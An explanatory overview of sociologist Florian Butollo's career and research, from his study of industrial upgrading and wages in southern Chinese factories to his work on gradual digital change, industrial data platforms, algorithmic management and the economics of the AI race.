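# Florian Butollo's career and his research on labour, digitalisation and AI

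## Degrees, posts and public appointments

Florian Butollo, born in Munich in 1976, is a German sociologist of work. He is a professor of digital transformation and work at Goethe University Frankfurt and studies how new technology affects factories, supply chains and jobs. His first large study examined factories in southern China. He later led a research group in Berlin on automated work and served as an expert on the German parliament's commission on artificial intelligence. In 2026 Suhrkamp published his book on why labour is growing scarce while automation advances.

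In his research on Chinese garment factories, Butollo asked whether workers gain when their employers move to better machines and more demanding products. He found that more advanced technology did not reliably bring better pay or skills. The same question arises when a German firm brings in AI software, so this work was relevant to advising politicians on AI. Another, more direct reason for his appointment was probably the research group on highly automated work that he was running during his time on the commission.

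### From an NGO to a doctorate

Butollo studied history, sociology and ethnology in Munich and at the Free University of Berlin from 1998 to 2005, according to *Florian Butollo*, an EconBiz catalogue entry based on German National Library data. From 2006 to 2009 he worked for World Economy, Ecology and Development (WEED), a German NGO, where he was responsible for "PC Global", a project to raise awareness of labour rights violations in the global computer industry. In *The End of Cheap Labour?*, Butollo (2014) thanks Sarah Bormann, who created the project, for introducing him to working conditions in global supply chains.

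The economic crisis of 2008–09 led Butollo to move from campaigning to research. Chinese industry was changing quickly, and he decided to study full time what the changes meant for its workers. His thesis was supervised by Boy Lüthje, who had also researched industrial change in China. A three-year grant from the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to the German party Die Linke, supported the thesis and paid for travel and fieldwork.

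Butollo did the fieldwork in the Pearl River Delta, the export region around Guangzhou. He had picked the knitwear town of Dalang as a case but, by his own account, had no idea where to start. Lüthje suggested that they travel there together and look around. At the local knitwear market Butollo was invited to the coming trade fair, where he made the contacts for his case studies. He conducted 63 interviews on the LED lighting industry and the textile and garment industry. Zhang Ye and Qin Yu were his main translators in 2010 and 2011.

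He also relied heavily on Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. A centre for labour research had opened there in 2010 as a joint venture with the University of California and the University of Frankfurt, and its staff were studying that year's strikes at Honda's Nanhai factory. Ellen Friedman and He Gaochao at the centre helped him throughout his stay. Qiu Haixiong and Li Gan, from another centre at the university, introduced him to the local LED industry. In Germany, the China scholar Tobias ten Brink commented on drafts.

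Butollo's doctorate is from Frankfurt, where he wrote his dissertation, according to The Conversation, a news site on which academics write. In the published book he is described as an assistant professor at the University of Jena, which was his employer.

*Florian Butollo*, a biography from the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics (SASE), dates the degree to 2014, but The Conversation reports that the thesis won the Jörg Huffschmid award in 2013. The jury probably read the finished thesis in 2013, and the degree became formal in 2014, when Campus published the thesis as a book. German universities commonly let candidates use the title only after they have published the thesis. The thesis also won a science award from the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation in Saxony and was shortlisted for the Estoril Global Issues Distinguished Book Prize.

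### Jena, Basel and Berlin

Butollo worked in the department for labour, industrial and economic sociology at Jena. He thanks two colleagues from this period, Klaus Dörre and Stefan Schmalz, for academic inspiration and continuing cooperation. Dörre and Stephan Lessenich edited the series in which the China book appeared. Lessenich now holds a chair at the same Frankfurt institute as Butollo.

Butollo held a post in the sociology department at the University of Basel before moving to Berlin. He was at Jena in 2014 and in Berlin during the parliamentary commission of 2018 to 2020, so he was most likely at Basel in between.

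In Berlin, Butollo had two affiliations at once, which can make his biographies confusing. Social Europe's *Florian Butollo*, an author profile at the online magazine, describes him as a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center and head of a group at the Weizenbaum Institute. The WZB is a publicly funded institute for social research. The Weizenbaum Institute, which opened in 2017, studies the effects of digitalisation on society. The WZB runs it jointly with several universities and other research institutes in Berlin and Potsdam. Martin Krzywdzinski also has roles at both, but more senior ones. He heads the WZB's group on globalisation, work and production and is a director of the Weizenbaum Institute, according to *Martin Krzywdzinski*, an author page at the Swiss business school IMD.

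That group was called "Working in Highly-Automated, Digital-Hybrid Processes". The name appears to refer to workplaces where people share a process with networked machines and software. SASE describes his projects from those years as research on how digitalisation affects supply chains and working conditions, which is close to his earlier work in China. The Weizenbaum Institute later listed him in a group called "Working with Artificial Intelligence".

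Three further projects had their base at the WZB and ties to the Weizenbaum Institute, as the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Dr. Florian Butollo* records:

- The federal labour ministry funded research on what the pandemic did to digitalisation at work.
- The European Commission paid for a project on regulating algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work.
- The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of academic research, supported a study of how global value chains changed after the pandemic. A global value chain is the sequence of steps, spread over firms and countries, by which a product is designed, made and sold.

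In 2023 Butollo completed his habilitation at the University of Göttingen. The habilitation is a qualification after the doctorate, common in German-speaking countries, by which a university certifies that a scholar can teach and research a subject independently. It was long normally required for a full professorship and is still one of the standard routes to one. Candidates submit either a second book or a set of connected papers. Butollo submitted a set of 14 papers from 2016–2022, titled "Digital Revolution and Gradual Change". Their common argument is that digital technology changes work step by step, within existing institutions.

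He also became a professor at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), with a focus on the digitalisation of the world of work. His Weizenbaum Institute profile still lists him there. It mentions his 2023 habilitation, so it cannot be very old, but it is out of date. Suhrkamp's *Florian Butollo*, the author page for the 2026 book, lists TU Berlin as a former post and Frankfurt as his current one.

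### The Frankfurt chair

Butollo's professorship is very probably the one that the ProLife Foundation and the University of Labour endowed in November 2022. Goethe University Frankfurt (2022) announced that it had signed a contract with them on 8 November for a new chair in "Digital Transformation and Work". The university then advertised the post under the German title *Soziologie mit dem Schwerpunkt Digitale Transformation und Arbeit*. Butollo's chair has exactly this title, and no other chair in Goethe University Frankfurt's *Professorships at the Institute of Sociology* shares it. His name appears in neither the announcement nor the advertisement, so the match is an inference.

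The exact date Butollo started at Frankfurt is unclear. The application deadline for the endowed post was 12 April 2023, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's advertisement, *Stiftungsprofessur (W3) für Soziologie mit dem Schwerpunkt Digitale Transformation und Arbeit*. By 18 March 2026, Butollo (2026) was signing lecture slides as a Frankfurt professor. For his start, 2024 or 2025 is a better guess than 2023, because German appointments often take a year or more from advertisement to arrival and he held the TU Berlin post in between.

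The advertisement describes a permanent post at W3, the highest German professorial grade. Applicants needed a habilitation or equivalent work, which Butollo was completing that year. The holder is to analyse the digital transformation of work empirically and critically, and also has duties in teacher training.

Trade unions are involved in funding Butollo's chair through the University of Labour, a Frankfurt institution supported by the metalworkers' union IG Metall and the German Trade Union Confederation. Its chancellor, Rainer Gröbel, said at the signing that the aim was to give students and employees the knowledge to deal with digital change, not to reject it. Jürgen Eckert of the ProLife Foundation wanted an account of what the technology means for people at work. These backers may be relevant because Butollo often writes about the role of employee representatives. Their support should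 not be taken to explain his views, however, since the papers in his habilitation date from before he could have held the chair.

### Advising parliament and the labour ministry

Butollo was one of the experts on the Enquete Commission on AI, whose full title added "Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential". An Enquete Commission is a temporary inquiry body of the Bundestag, the German parliament, in which members of parliament and outside experts sit together. Suhrkamp calls the commission on AI a committee of the federal government, but it belonged to parliament. Andreas Steier, a Christian Democrat member, points out that it had politicians from every parliamentary group, including those in opposition. The experts came from business, research and civil society.

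The commission's task was to examine how AI would affect the economy and social life. It divided this task among project groups, including one on work, education and research. On 28 October 2020, after two years, its 38 members presented a report of more than 800 pages. In *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, a statement for the Social Democrats, Röspel (2020) wrote that they had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled. René Röspel and Lothar Schröder, a trade unionist who sat on the commission as an expert, later compiled the passages on work into a reading edition for union members, because it was so hard to get an overview of the full report.

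On work, the commission found that only 6 per cent of companies in Germany were using AI in 2020, while another 22 per cent reported that they were testing it or were at some earlier stage. These figures come from the Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), the project group's summary of its provisional results. They date from two years before ChatGPT appeared, when adoption was at a very different stage from today. The group also thought that AI was developing too fast, and had too many different uses, for rules that covered every case. It wanted regulation to set the essential conditions and to equip the bodies that make rules to shape the technology themselves. In German working life, these are mainly employers, unions and works councils, which are elected to represent a firm's employees.

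Butollo's own position in these years is clearest in what he published outside the commission. In *Brüche und Kontinuität* ("Breaks and continuity"), an interview for a journal of social work, Butollo (2019) advised readers to look closely at which technologies have which effects on work, and where. In an article for Social Europe, he argued that AI can extend what workers do instead of replacing them, provided that workers' representatives have a voice in how firms introduce it. This is close to the project group's preference for letting the parties at work shape the technology, but it does not show that he wrote the group's passage on the subject.

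In 2022 and 2023 he held a second, narrower public appointment as a member of an ad hoc group on algorithmic management. The federal labour ministry convened the group for the Digital Summit, the government's conference on digital policy. The appointment overlapped with his research project "Democracy at Work through Transparent and Inclusive Algorithmic Management", which ran from September 2021 to August 2023.

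### Co-authors since the move to Berlin

Krzywdzinski has been Butollo's most important institutional partner in the Berlin years. They wrote the introduction to a 2022 collection on digital transformation and value chains in the journal *Global Networks* with Gary Gereffi and Chun Yang. Gereffi is an American sociologist who did much to establish research on global value chains. Butollo also worked with Lea Schneidemesser on the narrower question of who gains control when manufacturers begin to share data and trade through digital platforms. They published on it in 2022 and 2025, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's list of Butollo's selected publications (*Ausgewählte Publikationen*).

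Butollo co-wrote a second group of papers about the pandemic. In 2022, Cornelia Staritz and Butollo asked whether COVID-19 would bring globalised production back home, and their title refers to the limits of such a return. Butollo, Flemming and Wandjo studied digital work during the crisis. They discussed the mixing of job and private life in the home office, and found that platform work had increased while its conditions had become more precarious. David Wandjo also worked on a WZB project about automation after the pandemic. Krzywdzinski's profile dates the ministry-funded research on that subject to 2020–2023.

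Since 2024, much of the joint work has been on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code or images on request. That year Butollo and seven colleagues, among them C. Gerber and A.-K. Katzinski, published a Weizenbaum Institute paper on whether these systems widen people's abilities or erode them. In 2025 he published a study of generative AI and knowledge work with J. Haase, A. Katzinski and A. K. Krüger.

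## Industrial upgrading and working conditions in China

In *The End of Cheap Labour?*, the published version of his prize-winning thesis, Butollo examined whether factory workers in southern China were benefiting from the modernisation of their industries. The answer mattered greatly to the Chinese government. For three decades the country had grown by using cheap labour from the countryside to assemble goods for export. In 2007 the premier, Wen Jiabao, called this economy "unstable, unbalanced, uncoordinated, and unsustainable", and soon afterwards the financial crisis cut demand in Europe and the United States. Chinese households could not easily make up for the lost demand, because wages were a shrinking share of national income.

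The government planned to "rebalance" the economy so that more growth came from domestic consumption, which required higher wages and better social security. It also wanted Chinese firms to develop their own technology, designs and brands instead of assembling other companies' products. Wang Yang, the Communist Party secretary of Guangdong, the province around the Pearl River Delta, said at the height of the crisis that it was time to open the bird cages so that new birds could settle. He meant that more advanced industries should replace the low-end exporters that were failing.

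Butollo saw that rebalancing depended on the wages the new industries would pay. Economists broadly agreed that wages had to rise for households to consume more, but they mostly assumed that industrial change would raise them, and few had checked this inside the factories.

### The argument that upgrading helps workers

Industrial upgrading is a firm's or region's move to better technology, more demanding products or more profitable stages of production. Butollo's (2014) slides for a prize lecture in Leipzig, *Ein Ende der Niedriglohnarbeit?* ("An end to low-wage work?"), list three forms: new machines and production processes, new products from a firm's own research, and the creation of brands. The firms he studied took different routes, depending on their products, competitors and position in the production network. He rejected the idea that firms climb a fixed ladder from making goods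 for another company to selling under their own name.

Social upgrading is lasting improvement in workers' pay, skills, security, conditions and rights. Butollo took the term from Barrientos and colleagues, who defined it in 2010 as improvement in workers' rights, entitlements and quality of employment. A pay rise alone does not meet this definition, so a knitter whose wage rises with the regional minimum, but who learns nothing and has no prospect of staying, has gained very little.

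Much research on global value chains treated social upgrading as a result of industrial upgrading. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A firm installs better machines, develops better products or creates its own brand.
2. It keeps more of the final price, so its profits rise and it can spend more on research.
3. The new activities are more demanding, so the firm needs more skilled employees.
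4. It pays higher wages, because it can afford them and because skilled people are harder to replace.
5. As more firms do the same, incomes rise for broad sections of the workforce.

Chun-Yi Lee (2016), who reviewed the book for *The China Journal*, attributes the core of this argument to believers in the value-chain framework. Butollo accepts much of it, agreeing that firms that upgrade hire more engineers, designers and marketing staff and pay them well. But in his account, the argument doesn't hold for the rest of the workforce. A firm can keep the demanding tasks in separate departments, sometimes at another location, and simplify production until almost anyone can do it. It then earns higher profits and needs more skilled employees, but has no reason to pay its production workers more.

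Before Butollo, Barrientos and colleagues had already criticised the idea of an automatic link between the two kinds of upgrading as part of "Capturing the Gains", an international research network on how they relate. The network's studies of China compared employment and wage figures for whole sectors across countries. Butollo thought that such figures could show a general tendency but not its causes. For example, an average wage can rise because a clothing company has hired twenty designers, while its sewers earn no more than before. To distinguish this from a raise for the sewers, he had to look at how individual firms divided up the work.

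### Thirteen firms in the Pearl River Delta

Butollo chose the delta because it was China's main centre of export production and had a long history of low-value manufacturing. He judged that the crisis had hit harder there than anywhere else in China, that labour conflicts were more frequent and that the government's reform programmes were more ambitious. He then picked two industries that differed as much as possible. Textiles and garments had been central to Chinese industrialisation since the early 1980s and still needed many workers. LED lighting was new and technically demanding, and the state supported it as a "strategic emerging industry".

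He visited the region in the autumns of 2010 and 2011. The book's introduction reports 64 semi-structured interviews and data on 13 firms, and his Leipzig slides give the same figures. The book's acknowledgements mention 63 interviews, while Lee counts more than eighty between 2010 and 2013. Butollo's short summary for general readers in The Conversation, *Chinese industry gets an overhaul but there's no end in sight*, mentions 16 companies.

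Butollo selected the firms for their marked efforts to upgrade. He called them a "vanguard" and assumed that the effects of upgrading would be clearest there. The sample suits a test of the optimistic argument, since workers should gain at these firms if they gain anywhere. However, it cannot show how common upgrading was.

At each firm he first established what the company was changing and then how the changes affected skill requirements, training, employment patterns, pay systems and working conditions. He developed the indicators from industrial sociology, particularly research on Chinese "regimes of production" by Lüthje and others at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. He evaluated the interviews using qualitative content analysis, which involves extracting information from transcripts and sorting it into categories.

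Besides the companies, he interviewed local governments, business associations and experts from NGOs and universities. His slides do not list workers as a separate group, although the company interviews may have included some. Officials, industry associations and the official trade union federation in Guangzhou helped him gain access to companies. The study is therefore probably stronger on how firms organised work than on how workers experienced it.

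### Knitwear, fashion and LED lighting

In Dalang, firms upgraded mainly by buying modern knitting machines and rationalising production. They then needed fewer workers, and neither wages nor skill requirements rose. Work on the older mechanical machines had been more demanding and better paid. According to Bieler, a political economist at Nottingham who reported on a talk Butollo gave there in February 2015, a small group became highly skilled in order to maintain the new machines, while most of the workforce lost skills. Firms in the study that automated often wanted this loss of skills, and one manager told Butollo that "almost illiterates" could operate the equipment.

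Fashion companies had less scope to automate and focused on design and marketing. Some established successful brands in the Chinese market. Designers and marketing staff benefited, but little changed on the shop floor.

Conditions got worse at one large fashion brand when it introduced lean production, a way of organising work that aims to cut waste, idle time and unnecessary stock. The company could now hire people with no experience and train them for a few days, and it paid them less than workers elsewhere in the trade. This was probably because lean production split sewing into short, standardised tasks, which made an experienced sewer worth little more to the company than a new one. Lee similarly concludes from the knitwear and LED cases that workers found it harder to turn experience into higher pay once machinery had replaced their skills.

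LED lighting seemed the industry most likely to support the optimistic argument. Its forecast growth for 2009 to 2015 was 28 per cent, and a firm's success depended on its capacity to innovate. Most producers were small or medium-sized. Some specialised, some brought several stages of production in-house and others built brands. They employed many more graduates than the garment firms, and skilled employees made up as much as 30 per cent of the workforce, according to Bieler.

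The other 70 per cent or more did simple manufacturing work, even though the product was high-tech. Their employers were automating and expanding capacity for mass production, and by 2011 the industry had too much capacity. Wages in LED lighting were no higher than in textiles. In his slides, Butollo asked whether the industry was reproducing the problem of Foxconn, the Taiwanese assembler of Apple products where labour researchers had documented low pay and poor conditions.

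In both industries, the gains went mostly to highly qualified employees. Alexander Schröder (2015), reviewing the book for the *International Labour Review*, notes that these employees typically came from the cities, while the low-paid majority were migrants from rural areas with few chances to advance. For the migrants, short training, high turnover and insecure jobs remained normal. Schröder also reports that upgrading often led to job losses and longer hours.

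Production workers' wages did rise in these years. Butollo attributes the increase to a regional labour shortage and, in his article for The Conversation, also to strikes and other protests. He argues there that wages rose equally at modern firms and at firms that were slow to innovate. This is plausible, but all the firms he studied had made a marked effort to upgrade, so the comparison must rest on differences among them or on wider evidence from the region.

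Butollo thought upgrading had probably helped rebalancing by increasing household incomes somewhat, together with the general rise in wages. But most migrants still could not afford to live as city dwellers do, so domestic demand remained weak. He therefore thought that the many economists who spoke of an "end of cheap labour" in China at the time were overstating the case.

### Reviews and the limits of two industries

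The reviewers largely accepted the main finding. Bahl (2015) summed it up in the subtitle of *F. Butollo*, her review for the German site Soziopolis: technological upgrading creates a need for qualifications but does not mean the end of cheap labour. Schröder agreed that only close study of real companies could settle the matter. Lee praised the combination of theory and fieldwork and thought the book had opened a new debate on whether upgrading was making Chinese society more polarised.

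Lee's main reservation was that Butollo had written too little about workers' conditions, including whether they had a decent working environment and how they saw their jobs. Lee also noted that the government offered housing and good pay to attract professionals, especially graduates returning from abroad, but restricted collective action by workers. In Lee's reading, the government wanted social upgrading mainly for the top layer of the workforce.

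Bieler thought that nobody should have expected an automatic link between industrial upgrading and working conditions. In Europe after the Second World War, workers won higher wages and welfare states because unions and workers' parties forced employers to make concessions. Better machinery alone would not have brought these gains. He therefore urged the labour movement abroad to support Chinese workers' demands for independent unions and collective bargaining. Butollo also saw workers' own demands as the main cause of rising wages, but he wanted industrial policy to deal with the division of labour, training and pay systems as well.

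Butollo's 13 firms in one region are enough to refute the claim that industrial upgrading automatically brings social upgrading, especially since he chose firms where the chances of this were good. The sample does not show that upgrading usually fails to do so in China, and Butollo says his results are not representative even of the delta, although he believes they reflect a wider trend there.

Butollo's findings fit industries built on migrant labour better than they fit Chinese manufacturing as a whole. In *Who earns the gains from automation?*, Luethje, Li and Bormann describe highly automated car plants in the same province, run by Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Volkswagen with Chinese partners. These plants recruit locally, train their workers thoroughly and pay some of the highest industrial wages in the region. However, most of them opened with modern equipment after 2005, so they never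 had to change over from a low-wage system, and many of their suppliers still depend on poorly paid migrants.

### Chinese factories since 2014

Butollo's fieldwork ended in 2011, when many of the changes were still new, so workers might have benefited later. His next publications, however, were mainly about the industrial side, where upgrading had succeeded. In *Growing against the odds*, Butollo (2015) explained why the delta's garment industry was still expanding despite rising costs. Former low-end exporters had turned to the Chinese market or to better export goods, and had moved some of their operations to cheaper regions. In *A great leap?*, Ten Brink and Butollo (2018) found that local governments had caused overinvestment in LED lighting, but that competitive Chinese firms eventually emerged and beat foreign companies in the middle price range.

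The garment industry's growth did not last. Luethje and colleagues found that output later fell in Guangdong and in China as a whole, partly because production moved to South and South-East Asia. (The first author is Boy Lüthje, Butollo's doctoral supervisor, and the study draws on a paper the two wrote together in 2017, so it is not a fully independent check.) Their figures from the province's statistical yearbook show how differently industries developed between 2011 and 2019:

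| Industry in Guangdong | Output per worker | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | +45.5% | slight increase |
| Computers and communications equipment | +101.7% | roughly stable |
| Electrical machinery, including household appliances | +61.2% | −8.3% |
| Clothing and textile accessories | +80.3% | −40.7% |

Dalang still produces knitwear. China Daily's *Knitwear industry thrives in small town in S China's Guangdong*, a state media report from October 2025, puts its output at 900 million sweaters a year and describes machines that turn a design into a finished garment in about two hours. But *How China's tech transformation is putting the 'world's factory' in a tough spot*, by He, reports that many factories and workers in Dongguan, the city Dalang belongs to, have fallen behind while high-tech firms surge ahead.

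Later evidence on skills is more mixed than Butollo's. At household appliance makers, robots replaced experienced metal polishers, who had been among the industry's best-paid workers. Luethje and colleagues compare two large companies of this kind. One cut the production workforce in its air-conditioning business from 50,000 in 2011 to 16,000 in 2018, left the remaining assembly workers with highly simplified tasks and usually offered no retraining. The other used much the same technology but trained assembly workers to supervise the new equipment, and it tied pay to a system of job grades through which they could rise to skilled status. The difference lay in how management used the technology, which supports Butollo's view that the division of labour is open to choice. It also shows that some Chinese firms chose better than those he had visited.

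More demanding work did not always bring better pay. Yang and Luo studied eight car suppliers in Guangdong in 2017 and found that automation was increasing (*Machines replace humans?*, 2021). According to Luethje and colleagues, a 2019 study by Yang and Luo showed that the remaining workers had to master more tasks, but in most cases their wages did not reflect this. The optimistic argument fails at a different point from the one Butollo identified, because production workers became more skilled but their employers did not reward them.

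It is less clear whether wages in general kept up with productivity, because the figures conflict. Luethje and colleagues, using information from the provincial trade union, state that productivity in six metal and electronics industries rose nearly fourfold between 2011 and 2019, while average pay rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3. But their yearbook figures show much smaller productivity gains for two of the six, cars and computers. If the yearbook is right, pay in those two industries grew faster than productivity.

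National data point to growing inequality after 2014. *Back to Cheap Labour?* (Xia, Friesen and colleagues, 2022) uses official statistics to compare low-skilled informal work with high-skilled formal work. Real wages in the low-skilled group grew by 10.7 per cent a year from 2010 to 2014 but by only 6 per cent a year from 2015 to 2017, while annual growth in the high-skilled group rose from 7.8 to 9.1 per cent. Low-skilled pay rose to 49 per cent of high-skilled pay in 2014, then fell back. Many people who lost factory or construction jobs moved into low-skilled services such as delivery and catering.

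This resembles the polarisation that Butollo found, but Xia and colleagues measure a gap between sectors, whereas he described one within firms. They classify whole industries by skill and count all of manufacturing as low-skilled, including its engineers. Their results also pose a problem for explanations that rely on labour shortage, because wage growth for low-skilled workers slowed even though China's labour force had been shrinking for seven years.

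One possible explanation is that scarcity helps workers only when they have the power to use it. *Analysing wages and labour institutions in China* attributes wage trends to the balance of power between labour and capital as well as to the dwindling supply of rural workers. Chinese workers have at times exercised such power, as in April 2014, when more than 40,000 employees of the shoe manufacturer Yue Yuen stopped work in Dongguan. Schmalz, Sommer and Schneidemesser (2016), in *Neue Arbeitskonflikte in Südchina*, describe how older migrants were now demanding social insurance and pensions, which employers could neglect while most workers were young and soon went home.

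Events in Vietnam suggest that the sequence can also run in reverse. According to *The Political Economy of Social Upgrading*, a wave of strikes there between 2006 and 2011 forced the government to raise the minimum wage. Higher wages reduced the profits of garment manufacturers, who then tried to move to more valuable products and had some success. In Cambodia, similar pressure largely failed to upgrade industry, and workers bore much of the burden because employers made them work harder.

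## Digitalisation as gradual change, and who profits from it

In China, Butollo had found that the effect of new machinery on workers depended on how companies organised production. In Berlin he made a related argument, that digital technology changes work and production gradually because companies have to fit it into existing products, routines, institutions and markets. This claim unites the 14 papers of his habilitation. He calls the process an "embedded transformation" in the subtitle, which the Weizenbaum Institute gives in English.

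*Was zeichnet die digitale Transformation der Arbeitswelt aus?* (Butollo, Feuerstein and Krzywdzinski 2021) explains how this fitting works with the concept of a production model. A production model combines a company's products, the way it organises its processes and its relations with its workforce. Managers, employees, works councils and suppliers have to compromise to hold this combination together. Companies adopt new technology to pursue their existing strategy, and it may change the model over time. For example, high wages and competition from cheaper locations push German manufacturers to automate, but carmakers have automated only step by step in the 30 years since they brought robots into their body shops.

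Gradual change can still be large. Butollo and colleagues warn that sociologists who reject all talk of disruption may look only for familiar patterns in new developments and miss how much is changing. They are just as critical of theories of "platform capitalism", which in their view generalise from a few technology companies to the whole economy.

### Industry 4.0 and the missing growth

Industry 4.0 is the German term, popular from the early 2010s, for a predicted industrial revolution based on networked machines and data. In the most ambitious version, software would route each order through the factory, reserve the machines and materials it needs, and arrange delivery.

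In *Industrie 4.0*, Bauer, Schlund and colleagues (2014) forecast that such technology would add 1.7 per cent a year to growth in six German sectors: mechanical engineering, electrical equipment, cars, chemicals, agriculture, and information and communications technology. By 2025 this would amount to 78 billion euros in extra value added, including 23 billion in mechanical engineering. The estimates were based on interviews with experts. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, commissioned the study from a Fraunhofer institute, and Deutsche Telekom, Infineon and SAP helped fund it.

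Butollo (2025) writes in *Der Technologiewettlauf um Künstliche Intelligenz und seine Pathologien* ("The technology race for artificial intelligence and its pathologies") that Germany has fallen far short of this forecast. He says productivity gains have largely failed to appear across the economy, but he gives no growth figures. The forecast is also hard to check, because it concerned growth on top of what would have happened anyway, and the pandemic and the energy crisis have since disrupted German industry. Bauer and colleagues had also expected "evolutionary" change, so Butollo disagrees with them more about the size of the gains than about the pace.

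Butollo attributes the shortfall partly to costs that forecasts tend to leave out. In his 2019 interview, he pointed out that a company that buys a machine must also redesign its processes and retrain its staff. Whether automation pays depends partly on these costs, however much the machine can do in theory. Product variety raises them further. If carmakers still sold the simple, standardised range of Henry Ford's day, he argued, they would have automated production completely by now. But customers want variety and new models, so manufacturers have to keep changing their processes.

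Another obstacle is that companies lack common standards and infrastructure for exchanging data. Most factories also run machines of different makes and ages, each with its own software. Butollo also blames weak demand. Where markets grow slowly, companies compete through ever shorter innovation cycles, which are expensive but do not enlarge the overall market.

Butollo's thesis of gradual change applies better to technology that companies must integrate than to tools that employees can pick up by themselves. Generative AI spread very fast, and about a quarter of employees in Germany were using it at work in 2024, according to a survey that Butollo cites. Anyone can open a chatbot in a browser, but a company that wants a system built on its own data faces what he calls a long and demanding process.

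In the 2019 interview, Butollo said that the leading digital companies passed hardly any of their gains on to society. He cited OECD calculations that social polarisation had grown in all industrialised countries since the mid-1990s, when the commercial internet emerged. He blamed deregulation and weak unions for this rather than technology. He also noted that Amazon deliberately put its warehouses in regions of high unemployment, where labour was cheap.

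### Platforms and manufacturers

Companies also compete with one another for the gains. Amazon and Google became powerful by placing themselves between other businesses and their customers and collecting data on both. If the owners of industrial platforms could do the same, they might take most of the profit from digital factories. In *Who runs the show in digitalized manufacturing?*, Butollo and Schneidemesser (2022) investigated whether this was happening in the German market.

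The article draws on 33 interviews. In an earlier version of the study in *Data and Digital Platforms in Industry*, Butollo and Schneidemesser (2021) reported 45 interviews, which they conducted between January 2020 and May 2021. They spoke to managers at eight platforms, companies that supplied parts or software through platforms, and experts from unions, industry associations and research.

Five of the eight were software platforms. Such platforms, like Siemens's MindSphere, connect a factory's machines and offer applications that analyse the data, for instance to predict when a part will wear out. The five had gained little control over manufacturers. A platform becomes hard to avoid when each new user makes it more useful to the others, but for that to happen here, customers would have had to pool their data, and they refused. One software supplier complained of "data hysteria". Customers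 were reluctant to disclose even that an unnamed machine had run for 28 per cent of the previous day.

Software platforms also had to work with competitors' machines, because customers would not buy a system limited to one make. Their revenue came from subscriptions and consulting, so they needed customers who saw a benefit, but many customers were still waiting for proof.

The other three were marketplaces, which link companies that need mechanical parts with workshops that can make them. Their networks ranged from 240 to 6,000 manufacturers. The marketplaces take a commission on every order and choose the workshop by criteria that the workshops cannot see. One had analysed more than a million design files so that it could calculate binding prices automatically. Another told European workshops that its standard delivery time was two weeks, when they were used to four to six.

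Marketplaces keep workshops away from the final customers, so the workshops lose the chance to sell them design advice. Some workshops earned as much on marketplace orders as on direct ones, while others earned significantly less on some marketplace orders. Many used the marketplace to fill spare capacity.

Butollo and Schneidemesser called the relationship between platforms and manufacturers a "symbiosis" for the time being, but thought a few large platforms would probably come to dominate. In the working paper, they saw this risk mainly among marketplaces. The software platforms' good relations with manufacturers may partly reflect the study's early date, when few applications had got beyond the trial phase and there was still little profit to fight over.

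Schneidemesser and Butollo gave a firmer answer in their next study, *Unravelling the Role of Data in Industrial Value Chains* (2025), which drew on three case studies and 88 interviews with practitioners and experts in Germany. They distinguished data from transactions (such as marketplace orders), from the use of products (such as a connected car) and from processes (such as running a machine). They examined how each kind helps companies build intangible assets, meaning patents, brands, designs, know-how and other non-physical sources of profit.

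They found no data monopolies. Industrial data become valuable only when several companies contribute, and these companies compete for shares of the proceeds, so neither platform owners nor manufacturers had gained overall control. This counts against the theory that leading companies turn knowledge and data into lasting monopolies, at least in industry. But both studies concern Germany, where many manufacturers are strong enough to refuse a platform's terms, and small suppliers in poorer countries may not be.

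### Algorithmic management in two companies

The project on transparent algorithmic management dealt with control inside companies. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Algorithmic Management* lists Spain, Hungary, Denmark and Germany as the countries covered and gives the project's end date as February 2024 instead of August 2023. For the German part, Wotschack, Butollo and colleagues (2023) compared a food delivery service with about 10,000 employees and an engineering company with about 500 in *Co-determining Algorithmic Management and Artificial intelligence at work?*. They interviewed managers, works council members, union representatives and workers.

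Both companies used the software mainly to coordinate orders. At the engineering company, it changed the sequence of jobs but did not make people work harder. At the delivery service, it affected the intensity of work, because the app tracked couriers and assigned their trips. Managers denied using the data to discipline individuals, but the works council believed they did so informally, in performance reviews. The researchers found no clear evidence either way.

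In *Algorithmic Management and Democracy at Work in Germany*, Wotschack, Butollo and Hellbach (2024) report that neither works council could properly analyse or shape the software, although German law gives them extensive rights. The works council at the delivery service said management withheld information, while the one at the engineering company considered the software less important than pay or workload. The researchers recommend a right to keep negotiating as the software changes, along with agreements that limit its effects on staffing, hours and safety. They also advise works councils to use data protection law as leverage, since delivery platforms cannot operate without collecting data.

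A leaflet from the whole project, INCODING for short, reports the same contrast, with little concern about AI in manufacturing and open conflict in delivery. Both German companies had works councils, so the findings probably understate the difficulties of employees without one.

### The 2025 essay on the AI race

Butollo found far more concentrated power in AI than in industrial data. His 2025 essay in *WSI-Mitteilungen*, a journal of the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The argument has four steps:

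1. Data and computing power become essential inputs. Developers train the models on enormous collections of data, and companies in many industries then build the models into their work.
2. Few companies can afford to compete. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the cost of training GPT-4 at 100 million dollars, and developers also need data centres, advanced chips and scarce specialists.
3. The owners can charge for access. Use does not wear a model out, so its provider can sell it to millions of people. Butollo calls the income a technology rent, because it depends on how much users need the model and how effectively the provider can make them pay.
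4. Cloud companies earn as well. Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers on which other firms develop and run AI applications, so they take a share of the gains in every industry that adopts AI.

This is compatible with the factory studies. A German machine builder may keep control of its production data and still have to rent the computing power to analyse it. The industrial platforms in the 2021 working paper mostly rented theirs from Amazon and Microsoft.

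One of the three harms that Butollo calls pathologies is the unequal division of gains between regions. He expects the United States to profit most, since the leading companies are there. Other rich regions can specialise in applications for industries they know well, but they will pay American providers for models, computing power and chips. Most developing countries will be users at best. He argues that economic dependence also becomes political, because the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, can require American companies to hand over data even from servers abroad.

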